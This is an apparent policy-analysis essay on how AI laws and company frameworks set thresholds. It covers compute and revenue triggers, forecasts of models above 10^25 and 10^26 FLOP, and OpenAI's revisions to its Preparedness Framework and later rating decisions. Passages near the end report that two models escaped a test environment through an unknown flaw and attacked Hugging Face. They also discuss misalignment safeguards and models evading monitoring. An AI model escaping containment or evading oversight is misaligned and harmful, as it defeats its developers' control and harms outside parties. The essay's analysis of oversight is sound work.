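One objection to using a direct test of dangerous capability as the trigger for regulation is that it would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. This objection applies less to California's SB 53, which uses compute and revenue to decide who is covered. A developer can't escape the law by testing less, although poor testing could still let it avoid safeguards that its own framework would otherwise require.

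Weil and colleagues had defended compute thresholds three months earlier, in April 2025. The relevant comments are by Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI, who gave their own views, not the institute's. They preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones "at present", as long as lawmakers combined them with other measures. In their view, the special risks of foundation models come from the models themselves, and the developers who create them vary considerably. Compute is also measurable, and most developers are far enough from the threshold to know whether they are above or below it.

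They accepted that longer reasoning improves a model's answers, but pointed out that models with more training compute still tend to do better when the amount of reasoning is the same. That is a good reason to keep training compute as a first filter. But real systems use different amounts of reasoning, so a smaller model that reasons for longer can outperform a larger one.

A spending test also has a measurement problem, because a developer could assign engineers' salaries to product support instead of research, or divide its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious because so few firms work at the frontier. This is convincing for sham subsidiaries but less so for salaries, since many engineers do both research and product support.

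A company test also misses an efficient developer that builds a dangerous model on a small budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They think a sensible intermediate step is a law that uses compute to identify companies and then regulates their wider conduct. SB 53 largely fits that description, because its compute test identifies the developer, whose framework must cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models.

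### What developers have done so far

The executive order offers almost no evidence of adaptation. It required only reports and lasted fifteen months, a short time for planning and carrying out a large training run. Most models of the period were also below its threshold, and a company whose models are well below a threshold has no reason to change them to avoid it. Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, the only models above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's estimates, came out after the order was revoked, though developers may have begun work on them before then.

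Published safety frameworks are weak evidence that SB 53 changed behaviour, because the legislature found that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily. A framework from OpenAI or Anthropic may satisfy the law without being a response to it. Evidence of an effect would have to come from what developers added or removed once the duties became binding. The dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex was about whether the company had followed its own framework, not whether SB 53 covered it.

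Outsiders can see only part of how California applies the law, because incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's public records act. Official summaries of incidents, which will not name developers, are due from January 2027.

Registration should make it easier to see which companies the laws cover. From 1 January 2027, New York bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. Illinois's engrossed bill contains a similar rule, and under it the state would publish a list of the companies that file. The state would also charge companies $1,000 for each day they fail to file, or $365,000 a year, which is little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois's signed law requires annual independent audits of large developers, the first such requirement in the United States,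 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

A developer could be missing from the Illinois list because it stayed below the compute threshold, earned less than $500 million or ignored the law. Published accounts will often show a company's revenue. Its training compute will be harder to check, because the disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the number of operations it used to train its models.

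## Whether a fixed amount of compute still picks out the same models

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American one of 10^26 both date from late 2023. Even if no developer tried to avoid them, over time these fixed thresholds would cover more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced, and miss models as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind.

### How many models will exceed the thresholds

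*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 (median 165), and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (median 81). Both are 90% ranges.

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute the world will use for AI. One detailed analysis projects that it will grow 3.4-fold a year, while past training runs suggest 6.3-fold. They give the lower figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold. They then assume that 40% of this compute goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, a tenfold increase in model size comes with an 8- to 12.6-fold increase in the total compute used to train models of that size. Each larger model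 also takes ten times as much compute, so there are roughly as many large models as there are models a tenth of their size.

A simplified version of the calculation explains why the count accelerates. If the increase is exactly tenfold, then

models released in a year above the threshold ≈ ln(L / T) ÷ s,

where L is the compute of the year's largest training run, T is the threshold and s is the share of all training compute that the largest run uses. Suppose the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP and s is 15%. About 31 models then exceed 10^25 FLOP that year. If the largest run is four times bigger the next year, about 40 do. A threshold that always sits at a tenth of the largest run would cover about 15 models in both years. Kumar and Manning's full model gives nearly the same result for such a threshold, a median of 14 to 16 models a year, although its 90% range runs from 6 to 35.

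When the forecast was made in April 2025, about 30 public models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 ends only a few months later, which is too early to test the forecast. Growth at a constant percentage rate from 30 models to the forecast's median of 165 would give about 65 at the end of 2026. The low and high ends of the forecast range would give about 53 and 87. A count well outside that range would suggest that the forecast is wrong.

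Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. At a steady growth rate, there would be about 120 at the end of 2028, which is above Kumar and Manning's median but within their range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker support than if they were independent. The database leaves out many smaller models, so both probably undercount. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results a lot. Epoch's forecast for 2027 is about 10 models in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

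Cheaper chips bring more companies, including smaller ones, above a threshold. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. But the lower price doesn't make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP any more or less dangerous. The AI Act mentions "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to update its threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect the drafters may have misunderstood this point.

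### How much less compute the same capability takes

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates of how fast training methods improve range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. At 3-fold, a developer needs a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. Suppose a capability took 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The table shows how much compute it would take later at 3-fold, 60-fold and two rates in between.

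| Yearly improvement | After one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for the capability falls far below the EU's threshold after three years. At that rate, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 could match one that would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. That is more than five times the compute used in the largest training run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, which Kumar and Manning put at 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

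The fastest rate, a 60-fold gain per year, can't have held for three years across a model's general abilities. If it had, 4.6 × 10^19 operations would be enough to train a model comparable to a leading one from 2023. A single A100 chip at its rated speed performs that many in under two days, and nobody has trained such a model with so little compute. A 60-fold gain may be real for one year or for one kind of task.

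The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The figure of about 3-fold comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models by publication date, training compute and loss. Loss mostly reflects pre-training. Another method, finding the smallest later training run that reached a chosen benchmark score, tends to give a faster rate. Benchmark scores also benefit from training after pre-training and from learning from stronger models, and the compute behind those gains often goes uncounted.

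Heim and Koessler describe the same problem with effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods. Researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance to hold fixed, or on whether to test a model before or after its later training. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators not to use effective compute, although they consider it suitable for companies' internal policies. Erben and colleagues point out that the rate at which methods improve is also hard to measure for the largest models, because repeating their training runs with older methods would be prohibitively expensive.

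### What weakens the link between compute and capability

Regulators could correct for better pre-training by updating the threshold, but a 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argues that this would no longer be enough. When the EU drafted its law, pre-training took 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, so the total was a reasonable guide to capability. Developers now get more of their gains from other methods, some of which use little compute while others fall outside every threshold.

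Reasoning training has changed the relation between training compute and capability the most. A developer rewards a model for reaching correct answers, and the model learns to work through problems at length. The article compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. According to the article, the same amount of extra pre-training would probably have changed almost nothing. But o1 also spent more time on each answer, so training alone doesn't account for the whole gain.

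DeepSeek provides firmer evidence because it published the details of its base model, V3. Reasoning training raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. This brings the total from V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^24, still well below the EU's threshold.

In 2025, the compute developers used for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. That pace could not last, because reasoning training that started at 10% of pre-training compute would overtake it in about five months, and developers would soon run short of chips. But if reasoning training becomes a large part of the total, a simple sum of operations will combine two kinds of compute with very different effects on capability.

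DistilBERT, an early small language model distilled from a larger "teacher" model, kept 97% of the teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters. Training it took only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, a figure that excludes the teacher's own training. Large developers now distil models routinely. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger one called Behemoth.

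Synthetic data raises a similar problem. Microsoft trained phi-4 on text generated by GPT-4o, and producing that text took compute equal to about 25% of phi-4's pre-training budget. This has been described as an extreme case. The EU counts such compute, but developers have since begun using models in ways that are harder to classify. Moonshot, a Chinese company, used models to create training environments for Kimi K2, including tools, tasks and rules for grading the results. Developers also train separate reward models, which score another model's answers during reasoning training. OpenAI researchers credited this kind of system for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

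Extra computation at inference can also raise a model to the level of larger ones, within limits. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model like GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times its usual amount, and researchers need considerable time to overcome such limits. But on one test, performance kept improving as computation rose 10,000-fold. Barnett adds that if dangerous abilities require that much computation, they may be available only on large clusters, which governments could monitor.

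Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model better at programming by connecting it to files and other software.

DeepSeek's 20% figure weakens Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training, which relied partly on later training using little compute. They also expected that improvements after pre-training would not let a model skip several generations. That expectation has held up better, because reasoning training works only on a strong base model. If every developer uses reasoning training, the models with the most pre-training may still be the best, though all of them will be far more capable than their compute would once have suggested. Training compute is therefore more useful for comparing models released at about the same time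 than for predicting what any of them can do.

Even that comparison may be unreliable, as GPT-5 illustrates. OpenAI used less pre-training for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to the AI publication Transformer. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so outsiders can't be sure whether each one is above 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 is above that threshold and GPT-5 is below it, the American laws classify GPT-4.5 as a frontier model but not GPT-5, even though GPT-5 is stronger.

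### Separating drift from adaptation

A chip shortage and market pressure explain OpenAI's approach to GPT-5 more simply than the thresholds do. Transformer reports that OpenAI lacked the chips to scale up pre-training while also running experiments and serving customers, and that it was under market pressure to release a better model by the summer of 2025. Reasoning training was a quicker way to improve the model than scaling up pre-training.

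Developers have strong reasons to save compute even where no law mentions it. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a threefold improvement in training efficiency cuts the cost of a 10^26 run from $70 million to about $23 million. Smaller models are also cheaper to run for every customer, which is the main reason developers distil them. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 newsletter article, contrasts compute with the size of a bank. Banks generally want to grow, so a rule based on size works against their interests, while a rule based on compute encourages developers to cut a cost they already wanted to cut. The article concludes that thresholds push developers to search harder for efficiency. That is plausible for a developer just above a threshold, but the article includes no measurements, and savings on chips probably matter much more to most developers.

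A researcher could separate the two causes by comparing developers whose planned models were close to a threshold with those whose models were far from it, before and after lawmakers announced the number. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups tripled their efficiency each year before the announcement. If both then improve 4.5-fold a year, the rule probably had little effect. If only the group near the threshold speeds up to 4.5-fold, the rule could account for the difference, a factor of 1.5 a year. The comparison would understate the effect if developers near the threshold published their methods and the others adopted them. It would also have to leave out Chinese companies, because the chip controls gave them another reason to save compute.

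A change in the threshold would better show whether developers are avoiding it or only saving money. If the Commission raised it to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, developers that had been avoiding the old threshold would use more compute for their next models, moving towards the new one, while those that had only been saving money would carry on as before. Erben and colleagues note that companies have tended to put their efficiency gains into larger models instead of spending less on compute. If a company does this, it would be hard to explain by cost alone why its models repeatedly stop just below a legal threshold.

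The range of Kumar and Manning's forecast is too wide to use it to detect whether the AI Act keeps models below the thresholds. They acknowledge that regulation might discourage companies from releasing models above the thresholds but leave this effect out of their numbers, so the forecast could in principle serve as an estimate of what would happen without the rule. However, if a quarter of the expected models stayed below 10^25 FLOP because of the Act, the median would fall from 165 to about 124, which is well within the original range.

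### Hooker's case and the defence of a first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the best-known case against compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the existing ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relation between compute and risk is changing quickly, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. When she wrote, no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. No released model met the American threshold, so the threshold did nothing about harms from existing models, such as toxic text and leaks of private data.

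Hooker's main evidence is that small models increasingly beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and she finds more and more such cases on a public leaderboard. But she sorts these models by parameters, while the thresholds are set in training operations (FLOP). Falcon 180B has about 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B, but Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon 180B. The smaller model still won with about a fifth of the compute, which supports Hooker's point, but the difference in compute is much smaller than the difference in parameters.

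Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which are a first filter and only have to set aside the many models that almost certainly pose no large danger. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a pollutant's concentration passes a set level before it orders a full risk assessment, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

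The strength of this defence depends on how much a rule requires of the models above the threshold. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a duty to register a model is a small burden if the model turns out to be harmless, while a rule that restricts its use requires carefully weighing costs and benefits. The Commission could easily register 165 models, but it would be hard to evaluate all of them thoroughly.

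Without a first filter, a regulator would have to test every new model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that this would require thousands of expensive evaluations and would ruin many start-ups. Hooker's alternative is an index that combines several measures of performance, but as a first filter it would share the weaknesses of capability tests, which come late and are easier to manipulate.

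Hooker's argument about prediction can also support compute thresholds. If nobody knows what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring, a government has good reason to look closely at the first models to use it. But the same uncertainty undermines any claim that danger begins at a particular amount of compute.

The defence is weakest for dangerous models that the filter misses. Heim and Koessler think other laws can partly deal with these. They are unsure whether compute thresholds make sense for specialised biological models, which generally need about a hundred times less compute than general ones. In 2024 they could reasonably expect the relation between compute and risk to weaken only gradually. Reasoning training has since produced large gains within a few months, which makes Hooker's warning about rapid change look more convincing but doesn't provide a replacement for compute.

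Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a developer of comparatively small models, when she wrote the essay. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds*, which draws on the essay, proposes thresholds that change over time. If thresholds rose as the largest models grew, developers like Cohere would be more likely to stay exempt. That is a reason to check her argument carefully, but not to dismiss it.

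### Ways to move the threshold

Better methods are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while regulators' limited staff and society's growing ability to cope with a given level of AI are reasons to raise it. Lowering it soon becomes impractical. At the slowest published rate of improvement, a threshold that tracked the capability of a 2023 model trained with 10^25 FLOP would now be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. By May 2025, Epoch AI had found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, most of them far from the most advanced.

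Erben and colleagues therefore recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, so each review would have to allow for it to roughly double before the next. Regulators could publish the range they expect for later thresholds, which would help developers whose training runs take two to six months. A fixed timetable would also help developers that want to avoid the rule, since they could schedule a large run for just after an expected increase. Frequent reviews are useful only if the regulator acts on them, and the Commission has been slow to do so.

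A threshold tied to the largest known training run would adjust without a new political decision each time. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that it would also keep the number of models covered fairly stable, and developers would find it harder to stop just below a number they can't know in advance. But it would give the leading developers influence over everyone's duties. If the largest known run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set at one-tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25. If a company then announced a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26, and the developer of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would immediately be freed of the extra duties for it, even though the model was no safer. Erben and colleagues warn that companies could time or withhold such announcements for this reason.

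Hooker's version would set the threshold at a percentile of the models released that year. No single company could move it as easily, but it would depend on how many small models people release. The top 5% of 200 models is 10 models. If developers released another 400 small models, the top 5% would be 30 models, even though the most advanced models had not changed.

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that a regulator could realistically examine, but their proposed figure of 10^26 would do this only briefly. It covered two models in the spring of 2025, and Epoch's median forecast is about 10 at the start of 2026 and about 30 a year later. A model would also drop off a top-20 list when newer ones overtake it, even if it is as dangerous as before. Erben and colleagues accept this and would deal with older abilities through other rules,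 including the Commission's power to designate individual models.

The advice to raise the threshold along with the largest models makes sense if the threshold is meant to give early warning, because new dangers are still most likely to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Hyperdimensional argues that smaller developers will soon reach the same abilities with less compute, and that a rising threshold will miss their models. That objection is correct, and changing the compute threshold can't solve the problem. A regulator that wants safeguards on every model with a certain dangerous ability has to test for that ability.

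## OpenAI's capability thresholds

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds, tests its models against them and decides how to act on the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. Leadership can also act without the group, although the board can reverse its decisions.

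OpenAI published the framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. A company may change such rules because of what it has learned from its models, pressure from competitors, a wish to escape a duty, or some combination of these.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with its replacement, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

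| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical |
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| When to test | As often as needed to catch a real change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before any release or update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover; during development if forecasts justify it |
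| Safeguards for release at High | Must bring the risk score back to Medium or below | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Duty at Critical | Develop further only if safeguards bring the score to High or below; safety work may continue | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Independent tests if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and they are feasible |
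| A rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards, under conditions |

OpenAI also redefined the levels, and not always in its own favour. In 2023, one way for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which probably no model could do. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-defended critical systems, a lower bar that Astra later met. This change suggests that OpenAI was not trying to avoid the duties that apply at Critical.

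OpenAI raised its Critical threshold for automated AI research in 2025. A model previously reached Critical if it could do such research by itself, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of training compute. Now it must be a superhuman research scientist, or speed up progress fivefold over 2024 for several months. OpenAI had called its original levels speculative, and a single efficiency gain may well have been too low a threshold for halting development. But OpenAI wants to automate its own research, so it has much to gain from a higher threshold, and the framework includes no evidence for the fivefold figure.

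OpenAI removed the compute trigger entirely, though the framework's list of twelve key changes doesn't include the removal. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, effective compute doubles 3.6 to 3.9 times a year, so the old rule would have required a round of tests about every three months, even without a release. OpenAI noted in 2025 that better reasoning could produce new abilities with less training, and that more frequent releases required tests that it could run at scale. The first point is a good reason to use other triggers alongside compute, but not to drop compute. The second suggests that the pace of releases contributed to the removal.

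A critic quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* noted that the list also omits the end of required tests on fine-tuned models. The 2023 rules called for tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. The 2025 rules call for tests on a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests and has the best available tools. They mention fine-tuning only as an example, for models whose parameters OpenAI will publish. Outsiders can freely retrain only a published model, so the change makes some sense. But a thief could also retrain a stolen model, and OpenAI is now less likely to find out what that model could do.

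OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium capability levels because they had played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, argues that these levels helped people think about how close a model was to danger. When OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the first launch under the new rules, it reported that neither reached High in any category. The old scale would also have shown whether each model was Low or Medium.

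OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It argued that persuasion doesn't fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It now handles the risk through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The classification is reasonable, but no persuasion score can now block a release under the framework, as a High score could before.

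### The clause about rivals

Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* attributes the new clause on rivals to competitive pressure, which is the obvious explanation. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards after confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. The reduction must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival.

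The argument for the clause is sound, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if criminals can already get the same help from another company's model. But it doesn't apply to the danger that a model acts against its own developer, since a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model safer to run. The last condition is also weak, because the least careful company determines how far OpenAI can go.

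OpenAI's framework also lets it take rivals into account without an announcement. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. OpenAI did not invoke the clause on rivals in its August and September 2026 posts on Astra.

### Treating models as High

OpenAI's first decisions about its High capability threshold were precautionary. In June 2025, as its models approached High in biology, it described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks using a browser and other tools. OpenAI treated the agent as High in biology without having established that the agent had reached that level.

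OpenAI then extended the approach to hacking, announcing in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. The post describes High as including models that "meaningfully assist" with complex intrusions, whereas the framework refers to models that automate attacks or remove bottlenecks to scaling them. More models would count as High under the post's wording. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

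Precautionary classification is strong evidence against the view that OpenAI simply avoids its thresholds, because each label brought extra duties. It may also have been easier than proving that a model lacks an ability, which takes time and can delay a release. Many safeguards carry over from one model to the next, and OpenAI expected most releases to need few new ones. The first model classified as High therefore requires much more work than later ones.

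### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without misalignment safeguards that its framework called for. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developer or otherwise works against the developer's intentions.

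OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, which is that a model with both abilities might get past OpenAI's monitoring and undermine its protection against every other danger. The next column lists the safeguards required at High, including misalignment safeguards for large-scale use inside the company, without any condition about autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the column's heading labels the safeguards "risk-specific", so they are unnecessary where the risk is absent.

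An appendix to the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. It lists several ways to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. One is to show, through tests of long-range autonomy, that the model can't act independently. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement, and OpenAI has to produce the evidence for it. On OpenAI's reading, the requirement doesn't apply until someone demonstrates the autonomy, so it is less likely to apply to a developer that tests less.

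The wording was unclear before OpenAI had a reason to exploit it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, concluded that High cyber ability "probably" triggered the misalignment safeguards. There is no sign that OpenAI made the wording ambiguous on purpose, but it chose the reading that required less of it. This choice fits creative compliance more closely than the classification does, because OpenAI accepted the High label and disputed only one of its consequences.

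A complaint only alleges that OpenAI broke the law, and only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53. Tyler Johnson, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that even if OpenAI's reading is right, it would be hard to apply to the models that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, since they reportedly worked independently for days.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

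OpenAI's models may have already passed the company's highest cyber threshold, Critical. In the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped a test environment through a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face. Several safety experts told Nolan that this appeared to meet the definition of Critical. Johnson agreed, but noted that the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough.

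OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the classification. It later stated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September it called Astra, which had played no part in the attack, the first model it was designating Critical, so the unreleased model that carried out the attack had not received that label either. A model can also qualify as Critical if it devises and carries out a new attack strategy against a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's posts on Astra don't explain why the attack did not meet this criterion.

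OpenAI was much more open about Astra. The dates below come from its posts, except for the start of the rollout.

| Date in 2026 | Decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical; pauses Astra work that doesn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training; keeps its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarts the large run |
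| 1 September | Designates Astra as Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Begins the rollout, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group of testers |

In the tests behind the designation, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

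OpenAI looked for better evidence, against its own interest in a lower rating, when it could have simply dismissed the perfect score as contaminated. The definition's first route requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the examples in the post cover only a few, so OpenAI does not seem to have insisted on the strictest reading.

The higher rating also raised computing costs. OpenAI already monitored its strongest models during training and tests that used tools. Once a Critical rating became possible, it extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the inference being monitored.

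Astra is still weak evidence of what a developer would do without a recent attack. After the July attack, regulators and the press would not have believed a low rating, and a mistake could have led to a second attack. A Critical rating also serves as advertising to customers who want a powerful model for defence.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

The framework in force in August required OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connects the two-week pause to this requirement and describes it as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's own accounts only partly support this connection. The September post says the pause came after the Hugging Face attack and was meant to give OpenAI time to secure its training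 systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) links the threshold to narrower measures, mainly stricter security, more monitoring and a pause in any Astra work that didn't yet comply.

Some work on Astra therefore continued throughout. Whether this broke the promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all development until the new standards were ready. If it began with the formal designation 25 days later, OpenAI no longer had to halt, because it had already written the standards and restarted the large run. The framework supports the later date, because it requires a halt when a model has reached Critical, but only additional safeguards during development when OpenAI expects a model to reach that level.

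Under that reading, a developer can easily satisfy the duty by leaving a model at "cannot rule out" while it writes the standards, then designating the model once they are complete. OpenAI was also running more tests, so its conduct doesn't prove that it timed the designation this way. But the company controls both the date of the designation and the content of the standards whose completion ends a halt. The 2025 framework described safeguards in detail only for High.

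OpenAI did not soften the wording beforehand. Nolan quoted the halt clause as in force in late July, and the September designation uses the 2025 definition of Critical and links to that version. Under the framework, OpenAI was also expected to update it "before reaching such a level with any model", but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document on 18 August. OpenAI set out the new safeguards in blog posts. OpenAI's *Safety*, an index of its safety posts, lists no new framework between 7 October and 9 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release.

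OpenAI's failure to make the update looks more like a result of rapid progress than of avoidance, because a rewrite before August could have removed the duty to halt. A rewrite after the fact carries a different risk, because OpenAI now knows exactly what it has to give up when a model is Critical.

The change that mattered most for Astra's release came in 2025, when OpenAI replaced a maximum score with a judgement that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have repeated the capability tests on Astra with its safeguards in place, and the model would have needed to score Medium (two levels below Critical) or lower. OpenAI called the old method flawed, with good reason, because a model that refuses during a test may still comply with a cleverly worded request. In OpenAI's own tests with such requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for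 GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders cannot tell from these figures what rate would have been too low for release, whereas the old rule at least fixed the required score in advance.

OpenAI has since usually responded to a Critical rating by restricting access to the model. In November it gave that rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer in its programme for advanced security work. The 2023 rules had listed restricted release as a possible safeguard, but OpenAI introduced the Critical level mainly as a reason to stop development.

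OpenAI faced competition throughout these decisions, although the effect is hard to isolate. InfoCom reports that OpenAI later argued that its pauses had put it at a disadvantage and that it couldn't tell whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed shared standards to remove this disadvantage. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July and that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

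### Release labels and late safety reports

Before applying any capability threshold, a developer has to decide whether a model needs a safety report. AI companies usually publish test results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a release. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers "every frontier model" that the company plans to release, and in it OpenAI promises public results for "major deployments". The framework gives examples of frontier models but defines neither term, so what OpenAI publishes can depend on how it labels a model or deployment.

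OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, at first said that the model was "not a frontier model", but OpenAI later deleted the sentence. The label didn't save OpenAI any work, since the card was already public, so it is weak evidence of avoidance. The deletion does show that OpenAI was unsure how to classify what was then its largest language model.

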